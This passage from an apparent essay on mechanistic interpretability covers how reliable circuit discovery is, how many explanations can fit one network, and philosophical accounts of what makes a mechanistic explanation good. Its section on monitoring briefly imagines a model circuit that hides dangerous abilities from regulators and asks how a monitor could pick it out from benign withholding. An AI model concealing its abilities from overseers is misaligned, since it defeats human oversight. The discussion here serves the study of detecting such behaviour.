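If every comparison gives the same result, the tests may be unable to detect differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two ways to reach an answer. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the rest of the prompt and use a fixed table it had memorised.

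Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the table, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six.

| Comparison | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy when a circuit is tested on this rule | 99.9% | 57.7% |

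The score compares only the two rules' answers, so guessing would be right half the time. A circuit for one rule was of little use for the other, and the tests detected this in all six models.

This makes the main result more convincing, but the control is an easy case because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms in a language model might share the same heads and differ only in what those heads read. The circuits in this study could not show such a difference, because ACDC keeps or deletes each edge as a whole. ACDC also makes one decision for all token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still look alike. A finer method, such as the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained over single directions in GPT-2 small, might distinguish circuits that have the same edges.

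The study covers one family of models and varies only word frequency. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", also found that circuits with different edges worked almost equally well across frequency bands. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that task, so the size difference may be specific to copying.

### How many explanations can fit?

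It is possible to check every possible circuit in a very small network, but a language model has too many. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met the usual standards.

Researchers found several circuits that each reproduced a network's output without error. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and a single network could match several different algorithms, even when tested by changing its internal values. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

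A simple function shows how this can happen. "Exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two versions always give the same answer, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart, but only the first computes "A or B" as an intermediate step. Interventions on intermediate steps can rule out some candidates, though Méloux and colleagues found that more than one often remains.

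Toy networks may be unusually ambiguous because a Boolean function has few possible inputs. The Pythia results suggest that larger models are ambiguous too, at least when the explanation is a list of edges.

### Which tests narrow the candidates?

Repeating the search is the most direct way to tell stable structure from accidents of the method. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band. Across the five models, 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions recurred every time, compared with 1% to 2% of those found in a single condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This takes a lot of computing, about 736 hours of GPU time for the 75 circuits.

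A second search method helps for the same reason. The researchers repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients. Its circuits overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60, and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half the model's accuracy. The EAP-IG circuits showed no consistent advantage on their own band either, so that conclusion doesn't depend on ACDC's choice of edges.

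Testing on new inputs rules out circuits that work only on the inputs used to find them, and edge-level evaluation rules out circuits that depend on connections they leave out. If two circuits pass both tests, the results give no reason to prefer either one. The two circuits might be separate mechanisms in the model, or ACDC might be selecting different subsets of one redundant mechanism.

When the researchers corrupted one circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. If the model had a second complete circuit that shared no edges with the first, it should still have been able to do the task. The 75 circuits therefore seem to share a part that the model can't do without, along with other edges that can replace one another.

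One could test whether the model has parallel routes in that surrounding part by taking two circuits and removing the edges unique to each, first separately and then together. If removing either set alone does little harm but removing both does a lot, each set can make up for the loss of the other. If removing both also does little harm, most of those edges were probably never important.

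## When is a finer explanation a better one?

Naming an attention head gives more detail than naming its layer, and describing what the head's query matches gives more still. The extra detail may not make the explanation better. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar question in biology, where one can explain how a nerve cell fires by describing the cell, its ion channels or the charges inside a single protein.

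### What a mechanism consists of

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The entities are the parts, the activities are what the parts do, and an explanation needs both. To explain how penicillin cures pneumonia, we have to say what penicillin does. Similarly, naming head 9.9 explains little about GPT-2 small unless we add that the head copies a name.

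Later definitions are looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely adopted one: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) claim only that seeking an explanation in the life sciences often means looking for such a mechanism.

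A mechanism's parts are organised, unlike those of an aggregate, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of its parts. The attention part of a single layer is close to an aggregate, because its heads all read the same incoming stream and their outputs are summed. The S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small are organised, because the name movers' queries depend on what the S-inhibition heads write. A head belongs to one layer of the model's architecture, but the mechanism it works in is usually a circuit that crosses several layers.

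Every mechanistic explanation stops somewhere. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out, and point out that researchers in each field stop at parts they consider unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go down to quantum physics. A head-level explanation stops at "the head attends to this token and copies it", while a query-key analysis explains that step too and stops at directions or features.

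### Is a layer-level finding a mechanism sketch?

Machamer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incomplete description. A mechanism schema leaves out details that scientists could fill in, as "DNA → RNA → protein" does. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists often cover these gaps with filler words such as "activate" or "inhibitor". In interpretability, a name like "gate head" can also cover a gap if nobody has found out how the head gates.

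Early work on how cells make proteins gives an example of a gap in an explanation. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed the energy source and the place in the cell where proteins form, but no step that put their building blocks, the amino acids, in order. In 1954 James Watson filled this gap by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes, each fitting a particular amino acid. His proposal was wrong, because the RNA where proteins form turned out to be too similar across species to account for their different proteins. Zamecnik's diagram was less complete, but it had the location right.

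A layer-level finding alone is less than a sketch of a mechanism. The peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL, for instance, shows where something happens but not what happens there. Meng and colleagues' larger proposal, that middle MLPs retrieve facts and later attention copies them, is a sketch because it has parts, activities and an order but leaves out how the MLPs retrieve the facts.

A less detailed description doesn't always cover more cases. Machamer and colleagues distinguish abstraction (how little detail a description includes) from generality (how many cases it fits). In some viruses, the schema for protein synthesis is "RNA → protein", which is as abstract as the usual "DNA → RNA → protein" but applies much less widely. Similarly, "layer 15" has little detail but applies to only one model, whereas "a head finds the token that followed the last occurrence of this one" describes induction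 heads in many models.

### Smaller parts and clearer algorithms

"Lower level" can mean two things. In the philosophy of mechanisms, a thing is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is a working part of that mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a different division, which comes from the vision scientist David Marr:

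- The computational level is the goal of a computation. For the "Mary" and "John" sentences, it is to predict who received the drink.
- The algorithmic level is the steps and representations that achieve the goal, such as finding the repeated name and copying the other one.
- The implementation level is how a physical system carries out those steps. For a language model, this means matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them.

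Researchers have the weights, so they already know the implementation almost completely. They want to know the algorithm, and dividing the model into smaller parts doesn't automatically bring them closer to it.

| | Larger parts | Smaller parts |
|---|---|---|
| Where an intervention works | Restoring the stream at layer 15 helps GPT-2 XL recall a fact | Scaling one singular direction makes GPT-2 small switch between "he" and "she" |
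| Which steps the model follows | Llama 3.2 chooses an option in its middle layers and finds the letter later | In Claude 3.5 Haiku, queries for "opposite" match keys for adjectives |

Query-key explanations often do better on both counts, because saying what a query matches is a natural way to describe a search. But someone could list all 64 singular directions of every head and still not understand the algorithm.

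Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A complete copy of the weights would be perfectly faithful in both senses but wouldn't help anyone understand the model. Faithfulness therefore isn't enough, and they also want an explanation to compress what it explains.

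### The argument for more detail

One can put the case for finer explanations as follows:

1. To explain a behaviour is to describe the mechanism responsible for it.
2. That mechanism consists of all the parts, activities and connections that are relevant to the behaviour.
3. A finer description includes more of these.
4. The more of them an explanation includes, the better it is.

If all four premises are true, a finer explanation is always better. Many interpretability researchers would accept, at least in their own field, that explaining means describing a mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this in their definition of mechanistic interpretability and require a causal chain with no unexplained gaps.

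The third premise is false as it stands. A finer description can add irrelevant details, such as the exact values of a query along directions in which no key has a component, or wrong ones, like Watson's holes. One could repair the premise by counting only correct and relevant details. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan describe an ideal of this kind, in which an explanation contains "all and only" the relevant facts about the mechanism.

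Even then, the fourth premise is doubtful, because an explanation with more information can be harder to understand or use. Few philosophers of mechanism defend it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies being committed to it, arguing that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. Craver and Kaplan insist only that a mechanistic explanation must include some details about what happens inside.

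Critics still worry that treating completeness as an ideal encourages people to collect detail for its own sake. The encyclopedia's article on mechanisms partly supports this worry, describing scientists who use the latest tools to gather ever finer and often irrelevant data in the name of mechanism. But if leaving out relevant detail is only a convenience, the finer explanation still contains everything the coarser one does. The argument from proportionality challenges this.

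### The argument from proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say that she pecked because it was scarlet or because it was red. "Scarlet" is more specific, but it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. In *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, Yablo (2001) states the principle that causes should be proportional to their effects, and treats "excess microstructure" as a violation of it.

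Yablo denied that the scarlet caused the peck. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected with an example from mathematics. Suppose a variable Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have done the same.

In *Proportionality* (2021), on The Brains Blog, James Woodward accepts this objection and proposes a milder version. A causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as "she pecked because the target was coloured" does, or leave out one that does, as "she pecked because the target was scarlet" does. Woodward treats omissions as a matter of degree, and thinks they make a claim worse without making it false.

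This version of the principle counts against narrow explanations, but not against detailed ones that also cover the alternatives. In the pigeon example, "scarlet" is a poor answer because it covers only one shade. A chart listing every shade and whether Sophie pecks at it would be much more detailed than "red" and would omit nothing.

An explanation can also be too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that accounts like Woodward's can recommend explanations so general that they are virtually empty. For example, one could say that GPT-2 small answered "Mary" because its final residual stream favoured "Mary". The name favoured by the final residual stream matches the answer on every prompt and under every intervention, but citing it explains almost nothing. Craver and Kaplan's requirement that an explanation include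 some internal detail helps rule out this explanation.

### When any of several heads can do the job

Suppose three heads in a model can each copy the right name. Head A, in layer 9, normally does this. Heads B and C, in layer 10, take over if A is removed. The table compares the results of three interventions with those expected under three claims about what the answer depends on.

| Intervention | Actual answer | "A copies the name" | "A, B or C copies the name" | "Layers 9 and 10 write something" |
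|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Remove A | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Remove A, B and C | Wrong | Wrong | Right only if one remains, so wrong | Right, since other heads still write |

Only the claim about all three heads predicts every result. Naming head A alone is too specific, and naming the layers is too general. The better explanation here describes a function and identifies the heads that can perform it.

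A supporter of more detail could reply with a fourth claim, that A copies the name and B and C take over when A is missing. This claim also predicts every result, and it correctly identifies the head that does the copying in an ordinary run. We need the extra detail to explain why B's output changes after A is removed, but not to predict whether the model will still work without one head. The shorter claim may also be easier to adapt to another model in which different heads do the copying.

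GPT-2 small resembles this example, since other heads largely make up for the loss of its three name movers. But the heads are not perfect substitutes, and even small differences between them matter if the aim is to explain the exact size of the model's preference for "Mary" and not just which name it prefers.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar case in mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a motor region show preparatory activity. Briefly silencing one side disturbed this activity, but it quickly recovered. When experimenters silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing one side alone.

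Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of which part of a model to use in an explanation as a hypothesis. If a single head seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether a larger group explains it better, and if so, whether a few members of that group are enough. They also cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. An explanation that only named heads would need redoing whenever those components changed.

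### Is there one right way to divide a model?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. It rejects the assumption that every network has one true set of parts. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level.

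Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that how much detail is useful depends on one's aims. But they also think a model's own computations amount to a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to recover.

This disagreement matters for a known problem with sparse autoencoders, in which one feature may split into several narrower ones depending on the researchers' settings. If there is a true set of features, at least some of the resulting sets must be mistaken. Williams and colleagues think that they may instead be different descriptions, useful for different purposes. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that choosing features by the total length of the description, rather than by how few are active, avoids unwanted splitting and gives a unique answer. But they note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, so a unique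 answer under one measure doesn't prove that the model has only one set of parts.

A model can have several acceptable descriptions, but some descriptions are still wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same network. If two explanations predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong, whatever its purpose.

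### Does the extra detail pay for itself?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" for comparing explanations, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and unification, which means accounting for several observations together. In their judgement, circuit explanations do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, success on new data and appeal to general laws.

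A finer explanation can sometimes unify two behaviours by showing that they depend on the same part of the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the studies of persuasion and concept injection both pointed to head 29.11. If they had stopped at layer 29, which has 16 heads, we couldn't have told whether the two behaviours depended on the same head.

Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity. For an explanation $E$, that balance is

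$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. The formula also shows why the value of detail can depend on how much one wants to explain. Suppose a head-level account takes 20 bits to state and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the model's answer on each prompt. A query-key account takes 60 bits and leaves 0.8 bits per prompt. Using logarithms to base 2, their scores are:

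| Prompts | Head-level account | Query-key account |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 − 20 = −120 | −80 − 60 = −140 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 − 20 = −1,020 | −800 − 60 = −860 |

The finer account becomes better after 200 prompts, because its extra 40 bits are counted only once. This holds only if the account stays equally accurate on the added prompts. If it applies only to the wording used to find it, more prompts will make it look worse. Measuring the complexity of a real explanation is also much harder than inventing a number for it.

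### Predicting, changing and monitoring a model

Predicting a failure usually requires knowing what a head reads and writes. For example, the "keep in bay" errors follow from how a head divides its computation between its QK and OV circuits, and the layer number alone would not have revealed them. But even a detailed account needs testing on many inputs. Researchers found the limit of the head that connects the two tokens of a year only when they varied the year.

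Guaranteeing a model's performance requires more of an explanation. In a method called compact proofs, researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Checking every possible input gives a tight bound but takes an enormous amount of computation, and a good explanation can shorten the proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining a model may not be enough to predict the behaviour of a system that combines it with tools or other models.

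Changing a behaviour can take much less knowledge than explaining it. Hase and colleagues, for example, were able to edit facts at layers that tracing had not singled out. But the correction that made models harder to persuade depended on finding the right heads.

Monitoring needs a signal that keeps tracking the behaviour on inputs nobody has checked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a less precise explanation may be enough for monitoring. That depends on what the monitor has to distinguish. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one protects people's home addresses, and one withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A monitor that detected only the withholding would flag all three. To single out the first, it would also need to detect what triggered the withholding.

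A finer search also produces more false positives at the same threshold. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, 144 heads and 9,216 pairs of singular query-key directions. Suppose none of them affected a behaviour, and researchers flagged every score more than two standard errors from zero. If the errors were normally distributed, the researchers would on average flag fewer than one layer, but about seven heads and 420 pairs of directions. A finer search therefore needs a stricter threshold and usually more prompts, as well as fresh prompts for testing the result.

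The assumptions also change with the resolution:

| Resolution | What one has to assume | Extra data or work | Where the result may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The two runs differ in the right respect | Matched pairs of prompts | Other wordings or ways of corrupting the prompt |
| Head | Other heads don't hide the effect by compensating | Tests of several heads together | Prompts on which other heads do the job |
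| Query, key and value | The chosen directions or features are ones the head uses | Contrasting prompts for each property, or trained autoencoders | Properties nobody varied, or inputs the features reconstruct badly |

Autoencoders add the assumption that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.

A finer claim usually holds on fewer inputs because it adds conditions that can fail. But a coarse result can hide opposing effects, such as those of heads 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small, so it is not always safer. Anyone who plans to remove one of these heads needs to know about the opposing effects, though they may not matter for removing the entire layer.
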